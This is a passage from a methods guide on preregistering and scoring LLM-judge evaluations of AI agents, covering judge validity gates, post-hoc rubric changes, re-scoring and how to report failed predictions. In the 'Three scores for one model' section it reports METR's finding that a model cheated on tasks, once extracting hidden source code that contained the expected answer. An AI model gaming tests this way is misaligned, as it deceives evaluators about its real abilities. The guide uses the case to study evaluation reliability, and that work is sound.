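The baseline matters when developers compare judges. On the same summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 had similar agreement after the reversal, at 81% and 82%. But Gemma repeated its own scores 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%, so the numbering affected Gemma much more.

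In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a judge assess answers from two models, Gemma and LLaMA, in 1,000 medical conversations, first against the original criterion and then against its opposite. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. In a separate test they kept the criterion but replaced an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it, and the verdict flipped in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

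These percentages probably overstate the problem for current judges. Bagaria and colleagues tested only one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, though the researchers checked the quality of both. Some verdicts also shouldn't flip when the criterion is reversed. If the criterion is "recommends seeing a doctor" and its opposite is "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors fails both. The test is still worth copying, because developers can run it on their own judge and reverse the criteria carefully. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, generates similar tests, with some edits that should change the score and others that shouldn't.

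Agreement among several judges does not replace these checks. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clearer rubrics make judges more accurate. They gave the same outputs to five judges from three companies, found the rubric clauses the judges disagreed on most, and had a language model rewrite them. For comparison, they had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses. They used three datasets that people had already scored and sent the judges 129,770 requests.

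On a dataset of news summaries, the targeted rewriting raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The other rewrites had almost no effect. But agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (a difference of −0.007 on a rank correlation, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the registered criteria. Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting model can settle an ambiguous clause without information about which reading the human annotators had in mind. The judges then all adopt the same reading, which may be wrong. Developers can use disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, but people need to decide what the clauses should mean.

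Han and Kim also found a case where a judge's score contradicted its explanation. Under one criterion, any response that asked the user a follow-up question should fail. The judge correctly explained that a response had asked one and therefore failed, but then marked the criterion as met. Developers can easily reduce the risk of this mistake by phrasing the criterion positively, such as "answers without asking a question".

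### What to freeze

Once the judge has passed these checks, the developers freeze everything that could change a score. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that a new judge version can change the scores even if the outputs stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines the same instability in essay scoring.

Rules for ties and missing verdicts are easy to forget. The plan for *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) allowed a majority vote only if every judge gave a valid verdict. After the freeze, the researchers changed the rule so that ties and missing verdicts counted as abstentions. They disclosed the change, but the disclosure alone doesn't show whether the old rule would have given the same result.

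In the invented registration, the entry for scoring was "attached rubric and named judge". A fuller version would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Full text, with one passing and one failing pilot output for each criterion |
| Judge | One dated model version, with its full prompt |
| Material shown to the judge | The task and the finished files, without the transcript or closing report |
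| Settings | Temperature 0, three verdicts per output, majority decides |
| Missing or unreadable verdicts | One retry, then a person scores the output without knowing the arm |
| Order | Both arms shuffled together and scored on the same day |
| Validity gate | In each arm, the judge wrongly passes at most 4 of 40 failures identified by hand |
| If the gate fails | Two people score all 274 outputs by the same rubric, a third settles disagreements, and these scores decide the verdict |

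### Setting a gate that a good judge can pass

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, illustrate the risk of choosing a gate without a pilot. They wanted to test whether a language model could tell, from a partly finished solution to an arithmetic problem, whether the final answer would be right. They registered gates that the model had to pass first, but it failed them in two successive attempts, so they never tested their hypothesis.

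In the first attempt, the model rated four solutions to each problem. The plan required repeated ratings to put the solutions in nearly the same order, with a median rank correlation of 0.90, but the result was 0.400 across 31 sets of solutions. In the second, a model ranked ten solutions at a time. The researchers repeated 100 requests unchanged the next day, and 99 had to return exactly the same ranking, but only 78 did.

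Zhu and Zhang could have made the second result look much better by choosing a different measure. The top-ranked solution stayed the same in 95 of the 100 repeats, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. But they had ruled out changing the measure, and they reported the failure. If their later work had needed only the top-ranked solution, they could have registered how often it stayed the same as their measure from the start.

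Neither gate was realistic. In the first attempt, repeating a request typically moved a rating by about 0.007, while the two closest solutions in a set typically differed by less than a billionth. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. In later tests, identical requests matched about 80% of the time whether the researchers repeated them on the same day or the next, so the overnight wait did not cause the second failure. Models from four suppliers had typical same-day rates between 74% and 88%, so none of them would have reached 99%. The researchers discovered this through a pilot that cost three yuan, well under a dollar, but only after they had made almost 53,000 requests.

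They recommend measuring the judge's noise in a pilot, simulating the gate, and freezing the gate only if a good judge would clear it at least 90% of the time and a bad one at most 10%. The gate in the table above meets this standard. People label random outputs from each arm until they have found 40 failures in each, while someone outside the team keeps the record of which arm each output came from. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of failures in both arms will clear the gate 91% of the time, compared with 7% for a judge that wrongly passes 5% in one arm and 20% in the other. The 30 pilot tasks would supply only about 18 failures per arm, so the developers have to apply this gate to outputs from the main run.

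The comparison can still be biased even if the judge passes the gate. A judge with a false-pass rate of 5% in one arm and 10% in the other would pass the gate about 60% of the time and add 3 points to the tool's apparent effect. The developers should report the error rates for each arm even if the gate passes, and register a similar limit on successes that the judge wrongly fails.

### When a gate fails

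If a gate fails and the plan has no fallback, the prediction is untested. The developers can't call it supported or not supported, because a faulty judge can produce either result whatever the tool does. They also can't call it inconclusive, because under the registered rule that label applies when a working judge has measured the effect too imprecisely.

The order of the checks matters for the same reason. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into programs, preregistered that it would check whether the run was valid before asking whether the results supported the hypothesis. Otherwise, researchers can let their opinion of a result decide how serious they consider a fault. The study had 13 validity checks, or gates, for each of its two stages, and the second stage passed 12. The researchers still treated the run as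 valid because no gate that affected the data had failed. A plan should state beforehand which failures end the study and which only need a note in the paper.

A registered fallback can save the study if the judge fails. In the table, the fallback is to have people score all the outputs. The plan has to say exactly when the fallback applies. Zhu and Zhang had a second way of questioning the model in reserve, but under their plan a failed gate wasn't a reason to switch to it, so they didn't.

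Rerunning the same judge until it passes does not solve the problem, because three independent attempts would raise the bad judge's chance of passing from 7% to about 20%.

Developers without a fallback can repair the judge and file an amendment, as long as nobody has seen the scores by arm. They should make the repair using pilot outputs, then label a new sample for the next check. Loosening a gate because a judge has just failed it is harder to defend than repairing the judge. Han and Kim loosened one before their main run. They had required each judge to score every good example above its bad counterpart, but allowed one tie after a judge gave a pair the same score. They recorded the date and reason, and checked that the new rule would not have changed any other past failure.

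## Changing the rubric after the results are known

Suppose the judge passes its checks and the developers of the invented tool run their study as planned. The agent completes 55 of 137 tasks without the tool and 66 with it. The one-sided p-value is about 0.09, so the test fails. The data are still compatible with a rise of 15 points, so the registered verdict is "inconclusive".

After reading the failed outputs, the developers decide that the rubric was too harsh. They revise it and score the outputs again. Another 4 outputs pass without the tool and another 10 pass with it, bringing the totals to 59 and 76. The p-value is now about 0.02, so the result under the same decision rule is "supported".

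The developers may be right about the rubric. Because of criteria drift, anyone who reads a few hundred outputs will probably find something in a rubric to improve. But they went looking for faults because the first result disappointed them. If the tool had passed the first test, they would have had little reason to reread anything, and any faults that favoured the tool would have gone uncorrected.

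### Three kinds of change

A scoring bug is a mismatch between the registered rubric and how a judge or script applied it. Suppose the rubric accepts any report in PDF format, but the collection script skips files ending in ".PDF" in capital letters. Anyone who has read the registration can see that those files should count. Fixing the bug doesn't change the rubric, so the corrected score is the one the developers originally committed to reporting.

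An ambiguity is a case that the rubric doesn't settle. If a task asks for a table of prices and the agent produces the right table in the wrong currency, two careful graders could disagree about whether the table is "correct". Choosing between these defensible readings is a researcher degree of freedom.

Sometimes the new rubric measures a different outcome. For example, the registered rubric might pass only finished tasks, while the new one might pass any output that a person could finish in five minutes. Customers may care more about the second outcome, but the developers made no prediction about it.

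Developers who want a better score have a reason to call every rubric change a bug fix. One way to check is to give the registered rubric and the disputed outputs to two people who don't know which arm produced each output or what change is proposed. If both choose the label that the developers now want, the original judge probably made a mistake. If they disagree with each other, the rubric is ambiguous. If both agree with the original judge, the developers are proposing to measure something other than what they registered.

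### Which score should decide the verdict

On a strict view, only the registered score determines whether the prediction succeeded. The 5% limit on false successes applies to the procedure the developers registered, and it no longer holds if they can switch rubrics after a failure. Readers also can't see which revisions the developers considered and dropped. Supporters of this view can accept that the registered rubric is flawed and still argue that readers lose little by waiting for another study to test the revised one, since the developers can report the revised score as exploratory in the meantime.

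The opposite view is that researchers shouldn't base any conclusion on a score they know to be wrong, because registering a faulty rubric early doesn't make it accurate. This argument is strongest when the fault raises the tool's score. If the tool had passed the registered test only because the script counted 12 empty files as finished reports, the developers would have to report a success they knew to be false under the strict view.

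The two views conflict less in practice than this suggests. Developers who fix a bug are applying the registered rubric correctly for the first time, so even a strict reader can accept the corrected score. And a reader who rejects a faulty score doesn't have to accept its replacement. If the registered rubric is useless, the revised score is exploratory and the prediction remains untested, just as it would after a failed validity gate.

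If the rubric can be read two ways, the developers can report the results under both readings and call the prediction supported only if it passes under both. This keeps the chance of a false success at or below 5% but makes a real effect easier to miss.

| Change | Score that decides the verdict | Use of the other score |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a bug | The repaired score | Report the original beside it |
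| Settling an ambiguity | The reading less favourable to the prediction | Report it in full |
| Measuring a different thing | The registered score (if it is worthless, the prediction is untested) | Report the new measure as exploratory |

### How 14 labels can reverse a verdict

The revised rubric changes 14 of the 274 labels in the invented study, or about 5%. The test compares the two arms, so the result depends on how many of the changes fall in each. If the developers reported only that the two rubrics agree on 95% of outputs, a reader might think the revision hardly mattered.

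| Successes added without and with the tool | New totals | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 and 66 | 0.09 | Inconclusive |
| 4 and 10 | 59 and 76 | 0.02 | Supported |
| 7 and 7 | 62 and 73 | 0.09 | Inconclusive |
| 10 and 4 | 65 and 70 | 0.27 | Not supported |

Changing seven labels to success in each arm leaves the difference between the arms the same. If the developers could choose which labels to change, they would need only three, all in the arm with the tool, to reach p = 0.045 (55 successes against 69).

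If the fault had nothing to do with the tool, 10 or more of the 14 changes would fall in the tool's arm only about 5% of the time. The split suggests a connection, but it doesn't show which rubric is flawed. The old one may have been unfair to the tool, for instance by requiring a file name that the tool always alters. Or the new one may be too generous, because the developers wrote it after reading outputs in which the tool did something they liked. The counts would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the 14 outputs.

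The developers might also try more than one revision, which gives a useless tool extra chances to pass, just as extra metrics do. If a useless tool has a 5% chance of passing under each of three rubrics, its chance of passing under at least one is at most 15%, and lower if passing under one makes passing under the others more likely. But if someone writes a rubric knowing which outputs came from which arm, a useless tool's chance of passing under it may be well above 5%.

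### A finding that disappeared after re-scoring

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew the main claim of a June 2026 preprint. The preprint compared ways for AI agents in a team to communicate. When every agent received everything its teammates wrote, the rate of hallucinations (false statements by a model) rose from 0.492 to 0.658. The preprint called this contamination, meaning that one agent's mistake spread to the others.

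In the experiment, three agents planned a trip together. One planned each day, one handled bookings and one gave advice about things like weather and restaurants. Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination and gave the other two smaller errors. An LLM judge compared each output with six facts about the trip and flagged every fact that the output contradicted. In an unpublished, rebuilt version of the study, the average share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 when agents exchanged no messages to 0.554 when they saw everything, an increase of 0.265 (95% interval 0.225 to 0.305).

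The outputs revealed the flaw. With help from a language model, Rodrigues read 50 outputs by planners and advisors who had seen their teammates' messages, and classed 44 as reporting that the booking agent had given the wrong destination. A planner might write, for example, that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona. The judge had instructions to flag any incompatible statement, so it counted this warning as a hallucination. Agents who saw their teammates' messages had more mistakes to point out, so the flaw raised the score far more in their arm than in the other.

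Before re-scoring anything, Rodrigues wrote a plan that fixed the outputs, the prompt, the judges and the conclusion the paper would draw from each possible result. Three judges, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, would read all 1,832 saved outputs without knowing which arm each came from. They would label each fact as wrongly asserted, attributed to another source, correctly stated or absent. The main measure would count only the wrong values that an agent asserted as its own. The plan had four possible outcomes:

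- If the judges agreed with each other too little, no conclusion would follow.
- If the effect was clearly above zero and at least three quarters of its original size, the original claim would stand.
- If it was clearly above zero but smaller, the paper would lead with the smaller figure.
- If it was not clearly above zero, the paper would become a report on a measurement problem.

Rodrigues also wrote down an expected effect of 0.07 to 0.08, but the measured difference was −0.0208, with an interval from −0.0458 to +0.0041.

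Rodrigues also used the new judges' labels to score the outputs the old way, counting every mention of a wrong value, and found an increase of 0.1996. This reproduced most of the original effect, so switching judges could not explain its disappearance. The increase is the sum of −0.0208 for asserted errors and +0.2204 for attributed ones. By majority vote, the judges labeled 49 of the 50 outputs by planners and advisors as attributing the wrong destination to another source, one as giving the right destination, and none as asserting the wrong one.

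Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim, and with it the claim that a communication method proposed in the preprint did significantly better than sharing everything. Nobody can re-score the preprint's own runs, because only the judge's summaries were saved, not the outputs. The judge calls for the re-score cost $2.71 in total.

It isn't obvious whether this was a bug or a change of measure. The preprint defined its rate over what agents assert, so a judge that counts reports makes mistakes. But the judge in the rebuilt study followed its own prompt. Registering only the prompt would not have settled the question, so developers should also register a plain statement of what the score is supposed to measure.

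The corrected figure also has weaknesses. No person has checked the judges' labels. Rodrigues set aside 120 outputs for a human annotator before the judges started, but the human labels are still missing. A check on the new measure found that the judges detect wrong values an agent was instructed to state, but this doesn't show that they would notice a teammate adopting one. Only 10 trials used full sharing. Rodrigues also argues that the effect is equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.0663 either way, but chose that margin after seeing the result. Because the plan is in a private repository, outsiders can't confirm its date.

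Further runs in November gave mixed results. Rodrigues had two Claude models re-score the earlier outputs under six versions of the prompt, and one of the twelve combinations showed a small increase in asserted errors (+0.0246). In 40 new trials per arm, the difference was −0.0505 when both judges had to agree that an agent had asserted an error, and +0.0161 when one judge was enough. The registered rule required using the less favourable reading, so Rodrigues doesn't claim a null result for these trials. None of the later estimates is close to 0.265, so the withdrawal looks right. Sharing messages may still spread a few errors. In the original re-score, 2 of 40 outputs by teammates built on a different model, Llama, asserted the wrong destination.

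One row of the November results has a registered score that is plainly wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reached its length limit before it finished labelling, and the registered rule counted an unreadable label as no error. With one prompt, 442 of 648 replies had at least one unreadable label, and sharing messages appeared to reduce even mentions of wrong values. Rodrigues kept the row in the table and explained that it mostly records cut-off replies, so readers can see the registered result without mistaking it for evidence about the agents.

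### Predictions written for an older rubric

A rubric can also change between the prediction and the test. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, studied how well 49 language models give emotional support. They recorded ten hypotheses before scoring the relevant data, but then revised the rubric. Two of the hypotheses named qualities that were no longer in it, so the researchers matched "safety handling" to "safety calibration" and "presence quality" to "emotional calibration". They disclosed this mapping and reported both hypotheses as falsified.

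The first prediction was that safety scores would jump between the smallest models and the next size up. In all four model families, the increase fell short of even the lower of two registered thresholds, probably because the smallest models already scored near the maximum. The mapping is a minor concern here, since the two names seem to describe much the same quality.

The second hypothesis predicted the order in which safety, restraint in giving advice and presence quality would improve as models grew. It is less clear that emotional calibration is what Huang and colleagues originally meant by presence quality. The prediction fails either way, because the safety scores never made the jump that the order required. If the failure had depended on presence quality alone, "untested" would have been a fairer verdict than "falsified". Huang and colleagues chose not to redefine the order to fit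 the data. But they recorded the hypotheses only internally, so outsiders can't check when they wrote them or changed the rubric.

Huang and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, would do worse than dense models, which use all of it, when the number of active parameters was similar. The raw scores mostly showed the opposite. An audit then found that the dense models had leaked their private reasoning into replies much more often than the mixture-of-experts models. The dense models' rates ranged from 72% for the smallest to 28% for the largest, while the largest mixture-of-experts model never leaked its reasoning. Excluding the affected conversations reversed the result for the largest pair of models but not for the middle pair. Huang and colleagues reported the results with and without those conversations and downgraded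 the finding to exploratory.

### Three scores for one model

METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

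| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

These rules measure different things. Counting an attempt as a failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but may understate its ability, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success measures whether the model can pass by any means. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it is not a neutral choice.

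The 11.3-hour figure comes from METR's standard rule, which already existed, so METR could not have chosen the figure for effect. That makes it the best choice for the headline, though METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

### Why correcting only the failures is biased

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 programming problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems, and in 35.5% the tests were narrow enough to reject working solutions.

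Auditing failures is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct work, but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong work, because a problem with such a test will usually look solved. The 59.4% figure also doesn't describe the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the audit gives no rate for the 362 problems the engineers didn't review.

OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. If it had instead used this audit to correct models' scores, every correction would have changed a failure to a success, so the scores of models with more failures could have risen more.

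The developers of the hypothetical tool would make the same mistake if they reread only the failed outputs. Suppose the judge had also wrongly passed 2 outputs produced without the tool and 8 produced with it. Re-scoring every output would then give 57 and 68 successes, and the p-value would return to about 0.09.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, shows how large this bias can be. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Pall first scored the answers by strict rules that compare their wording and numbers with a reference answer. An LLM judge then assessed whether the content was right, both for answers that had passed and for those that had failed, except on 62 yes-or-no questions. Pall could therefore compare the strict ranking with two others, one in which the judge's verdict was final and one in which the judge could pass a failed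 answer but could not fail one that had passed.

| Model | Strict rules | Judge's verdict is final | Judge can only rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1st | 9th | 8th (tied) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 3rd | 10th | 1st (tied) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10th | 1st | 8th (tied) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 12th | 7th (tied) | 1st (tied) |

The judge accepted 93 of the 99 DeepSeek answers it reviewed that had failed under the strict rules. This moved DeepSeek from last place to a tie for first with LLaMA in the rescue-only ranking, which counts the failed answers the judge accepted but ignores the passing answers it rejected. The judge rejected 13.5% of LLaMA's passing answers, the highest share for any model. Counting the accepted failures also reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 14.5 points to 3.9.

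Pall avoids calling the judge's scores "semantic" or "corrected" because the judge, a small model, also makes mistakes. In 174 cases where it disagreed with a second LLM judge, a human reviewer sided with the first judge only 43% of the time. Fourteen of those cases were DeepSeek answers. The first judge had accepted ten, and the reviewer rejected seven of those. The strict score is still the right one for a company whose software can read answers only in a fixed format, but it is a poor measure of how well a model understands the regulations.

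A preregistered rule in the same study was ambiguous. Pall had planned to treat DeepSeek's rise from last place to first as a central finding only if the judge supported it. But the rule didn't specify how to combine the judge's verdicts with the strict scores, and the rise to first appeared only when the judge could only rescue. Pall reported both results and presented the disagreement as a finding about scoring. Under the less favourable reading, the rise would not have qualified as a central finding.

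### How to re-score a study

Developers who find a fault after seeing the results can limit the damage by working in this order:

1. Keep the registered score and its verdict, and save every output so that other people can score it again.
2. State the trigger. Readers need to know who noticed the fault, how many outputs from each arm that person had read, and whether they already knew the result. It is better still to register a check that will happen whatever the result, such as having an outsider read 20 passes and 20 failures from each arm.
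3. Hide the arms from the people who revise the rubric as well as from those who apply it. If the whole team already knows which output came from which arm, somebody else should do both jobs.
4. Fix the new rubric, the judges and the decision rules before re-scoring, including what the report will claim if the new result is worse.
5. Re-score every output, including those that passed. If the judge has changed too, the new judge should also apply the old rubric, so that readers can separate the two changes.
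6. Publish the old and new scores with a table of changed labels.
7. Confirm the revised result on fresh outputs.

Developers who can't decide between several versions of a rubric can fix them all beforehand and report every result. Han and Kim sealed six versions under a hash before their main evaluation. They also listed every later change to their plan with its date and the stage of the experiment, which makes it easier to see what they could have known when they made each change.

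For the invented study, the table of changed labels would look like this:

| Old label and new label | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | 55 | 66 |
| Fail, pass | 4 | 10 |
| Pass, fail | 0 | 0 |
| Fail, fail | 78 | 61 |

The zeros are worth printing because they show that the developers re-scored the passes and changed none of them. Without that row, readers couldn't tell whether anyone had checked. The developers should also publish the 14 outputs whose scores changed, each with the rubric clause responsible, so that readers can judge whether the old rubric was unfair to the tool.

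Fresh outputs are necessary because the developers shaped the revised rubric around the old ones. A new run can also fix problems that re-scoring can't. In one of Rodrigues's November comparisons, which used Claude Opus 5.5 agents, 305 of 1,440 replies stopped at a length limit, and all but one came from teams that shared messages. Under the registered rule, this was too many to test the difference. Rodrigues repeated the comparison with a higher limit, and no replies were cut off. Asserted errors fell by about as much as before (0.138, compared with 0.133), so the unfinished replies probably didn't cause the earlier drop.

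The developers of the invented tool would register the revised rubric for a second study on new tasks. If the tool adds 12 points, as estimated from the revised scores, another 137 tasks in each arm would give them about a 66% chance of passing, and they would need about 200 in each arm for an 80% chance. But 12 points is probably an overestimate, because they adopted the revised rubric after seeing outputs whose scores it would raise, so they should plan for more than 200.

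## Reporting a primary prediction that failed

If the developers of the invented tool keep the registered rubric, they have a failed test to report. There were 55 successes in 137 tasks without the tool and 66 in 137 with it. Before writing the report, they need to work out whether the data refuted the prediction or left it undecided, or whether the study never tested it.

Developers should first check whether the study tested the prediction. A failed validity gate leaves a prediction untested, and so can a fault in running the study. Suppose the agent completes 55 tasks without the tool and 56 with it, but the logs show that an installation error stopped the tool from loading in 120 of the 137 runs meant to use it. The study then mostly compared the agent without the tool to the same agent without the tool. If the developers registered a gate that this error fails, such as a minimum number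 of runs in which the tool loads, the prediction is untested. If they didn't, they should report the registered verdict and describe the fault beside it. They should also plan to read the same logs when a prediction succeeds.

If the instrument and the execution were sound, the confidence interval shows which of the other two diagnoses applies. With 55 and 66 successes, the rise is 8.0 points, with a 90% interval from about −1.8 to 17.9. Its upper end is the one-sided 95% limit in the registered decision rule. The interval includes both zero and the predicted 15 points, so the question is undecided. With 55 and 56 successes, and a tool that loaded every time, the interval runs from about −9.0 to 10.5. This interval excludes 15 points, so the data refute the prediction, although the tool could still add 10 points.

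### How much a failed test should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks the tool is equally likely to add 15 points or to do nothing, and learns only that a test with 80% power failed. A tool that adds 15 points fails such a test 20% of the time, and a useless one fails it 95% of the time. The reader's probability that the tool works should fall from 50% to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. With only 60 runs in each arm, the power would have been 50%, and the probability should fall only to 34%.

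The figure of 17% is the same whether the agent completed 66 tasks with the tool or 56, because it averages over every way the test could fail. The estimates allow a better calculation. If d is the observed rise and s is its standard error, both in percentage points, the data favour a 15-point effect over no effect by a factor of about

exp{[(d ÷ s)² − ((15 − d) ÷ s)²] ÷ 2}

With 66 successes, the observed rise is 1.34 standard errors above zero and 1.17 standard errors below the predicted 15. The factor is therefore about 1.25, so the failed test should make this reader very slightly more confident in the tool. With 56 successes, the factor is about 0.06, which is strong evidence against the predicted effect.

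| What the reader learns | Belief after 55 and 66 successes | Belief after 55 and 56 successes |
|---|---|---|
| The test failed | 17% | 17% |
| The verdict under the three-way rule | Just over 50% (inconclusive) | 6% (not supported) |
| The estimate and its standard error | 56% | 5% |

The three-way rule gives readers most of the information that "failed" alone omits. But the calculation considers only two possibilities, no rise and a rise of 15 points, and the tool's true effect might well be in between. A true rise of 8 points would fit the first result about 2.5 times as well as no rise, and about twice as well as a rise of 15. Readers can work this out only if the developers report the estimate and the interval.

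### Order and wording

The verdict belongs in the abstract, in the words of the decision rule. The estimate and its interval come next, followed by the registered secondary metrics, the exploratory analyses, and what a new study would test. This order puts first the results that the developers had least freedom to choose. For the first result, they could write:

> We predicted that the tool would raise task completion from 40% to 55%. The result was inconclusive. The agent completed 55 of 137 tasks without the tool and 66 of 137 with it, a rise of 8.0 percentage points (90% interval −1.8 to 17.9). Because this test failed, we make no claims about cost, time, repairs or steps, as our plan requires, but we report all four results. After reading the transcripts, we noticed that most of the gain came from tasks that take a person more than an hour. We will test this on new tasks.

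Many misleading sentences about failed predictions are accurate word for word. They usually mislead because of what they leave out or which result they put first.

| Sentence to avoid | Problem | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Completion showed a promising trend (p = 0.09)." | It makes a failed test sound like one that was about to pass | "Completion rose by 8.0 points, and the interval includes both zero and the rise we predicted." |
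| "The tool does not improve completion." | The study can't rule out a useful improvement | "The study did not settle whether the tool improves completion." |
| "Although completion did not rise significantly, the tool significantly reduced costs." | The failure becomes an aside, and the plan allowed no claim about cost after it | "The primary test failed. Costs were lower with the tool (p = 0.004), but under our plan this does not support a claim." |
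| "The tool helps with long tasks." | Readers will assume the developers had planned to look at long tasks | "After the run, we noticed that the agent completed 19 of 40 long tasks with the tool and 9 of 40 without it." |

If the agent had completed 56 tasks with the tool, calling the result "inconclusive" would be too generous to the prediction. The developers could write: "The result does not support our prediction. It rules out a 15-point rise but not a 10-point rise."

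The last part of the report should be specific enough for someone to act on. A reader told only that "more research is needed" doesn't know what study to run or how large it should be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 8 points, the developers would need about 470 tasks in each arm. They could check the result for long tasks with fewer. If the tool really raises completion of those tasks from 9 in 40 to 19 in 40, they would need about 42 long tasks in each arm. But they have probably overestimated this effect, because they noticed the group for its striking result. If the true rise is half as large, they would need about 160 in each arm.

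### Questions to ask after a failure

*The Primary Outcome Fails* (Pocock and Stone, 2016), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, gives medical researchers twelve questions to ask about a trial whose primary outcome is negative. According to The Hospitalist, which covers hospital medicine, the usual view is that any other result from such a trial can only suggest hypotheses. Pocock and Stone argue against this strict convention, and call it "overly simplistic" to label every trial positive or negative depending on whether p is below 0.05. But they also say that a hypothesis fixed in advance protects researchers from false positive claims, according to Maestro Database's summary of the review, also titled *The primary outcome fails* (2016).

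First10EM's *Primary outcome fails* lists questions to ask after such a failure. Five concern the trial's design and conduct: whether it was underpowered, whether the outcome, population and treatment were appropriate, and whether the researchers ran it properly. The developers of the invented tool can ask whether they used too few tasks, whether the rubric missed something users care about, whether the tasks suited the tool, whether 50 steps were enough for the agent to benefit from the tool, and how many runs crashed. The answers may explain the failure and improve the next study, but the prediction still failed.

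Four questions are about finding a positive result in the same data: whether there is some sign of benefit, and whether subgroups, secondary outcomes or alternative analyses show one. These are the riskiest questions because answering them reopens the search through metrics and subgroups that the registration was meant to prevent.

The developers could also consider claiming noninferiority, meaning that the new treatment is not much worse than the old one, which can matter if it is cheaper or safer. With 66 successes, they can rule out a loss of more than 2 points in completion, but with 56 they can rule out only a loss of more than 9, and few users would call a 9-point loss "no worse". Developers who might want to make this claim should register the largest loss they would accept, because after seeing the result they can always choose a margin that fits it.

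The remaining two questions are whether additional positive evidence exists outside the trial and whether there is a strong biological rationale. Outside evidence is the better reason to take a secondary result seriously, as it was for the carvedilol advisers, because the researchers didn't select it from the same data. A rationale is a weaker reason, since the developers presumably had one before the study and the prediction still failed.

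Answering most of the twelve questions can give the developers a reason to discount a failure, so they should ask similar questions about a success, such as whether the rubric was too lenient or the tasks suited the tool unusually well.

### Keeping the verdict and exploring elsewhere

The SPECFORM trial's wording was fixed in advance to counter the temptation to rescue a failed prediction. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, Panossian (2026) asked two language models to turn psychological theories into small programs. Half the time the theories were written in connected prose, and half the time as labelled instructions that specified what to hold fixed, what to change and how the output should respond. Panossian predicted that the labelled format would make the two models' programs behave more alike, both when one input changed and when two changed together. Each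 of these two hypotheses was tested against 27 criteria under two scoring methods, for a total of 108 evaluations. Only 19 passed, and the verdict for both hypotheses was "not supported".

The plan specified which sentence Panossian could publish for each outcome. If a valid run missed any criterion, Panossian had to report that the hypothesis "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions", then list every failed criterion with the estimates and their exact p-values. The plan also ruled out presenting a secondary result "as a partial or consolation finding".

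One encouraging result fell short of the planned minimum on a required check. When two inputs changed together, the labelled format brought the two models' programs closer by 0.517 on a scale from −2 to 2, where the plan required at least 0.15. The p-value was 0.00125, low enough to survive a correction for all 20 tests in the study. But when Panossian replaced the responses with their ranks, as the plan also required, the improvement was only 0.069. The original scale may exaggerate a small effect, or 0.15 may be harder to reach with ranks. Panossian thought of the second explanation only after seeing the results, and did not change the verdict.

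The rule against offering secondary analyses as consolation doesn't strictly cover this result, because the distance between programs was one of two primary endpoints. Its size is therefore part of the registered result. Panossian was right to include it in the abstract, since an overall verdict based on so many criteria is not very informative and the two endpoints failed in different ways.

The other endpoint was how reliably a program could be matched with the other model's program for the same theory. It stayed between 0.469 and 0.523, where chance is 0.5 and the plan required 0.80. The labelled format never improved it by more than about 0.01, and the p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.03 or less, so the registered minimum improvement of 0.15 is hard to reconcile with the data. We can't tell whether the trial could have detected a real improvement, because it had no positive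 control, a case with a known effect used to check that the method finds it. This is a practical concern because most changes to the programs' inputs left a typical output unchanged.

Sion (2026) used positive controls in *Before the Choice*, but only after the primary prediction had failed. Sion tested whether a language model that is about to choose between two routes through a maze-like graph also holds information about the route it will reject. Sion trained a probe, a small separate model, to identify a particular point on the rejected route from the language model's internal state. The registered rule required the probe to beat four simpler methods on a sealed test set.

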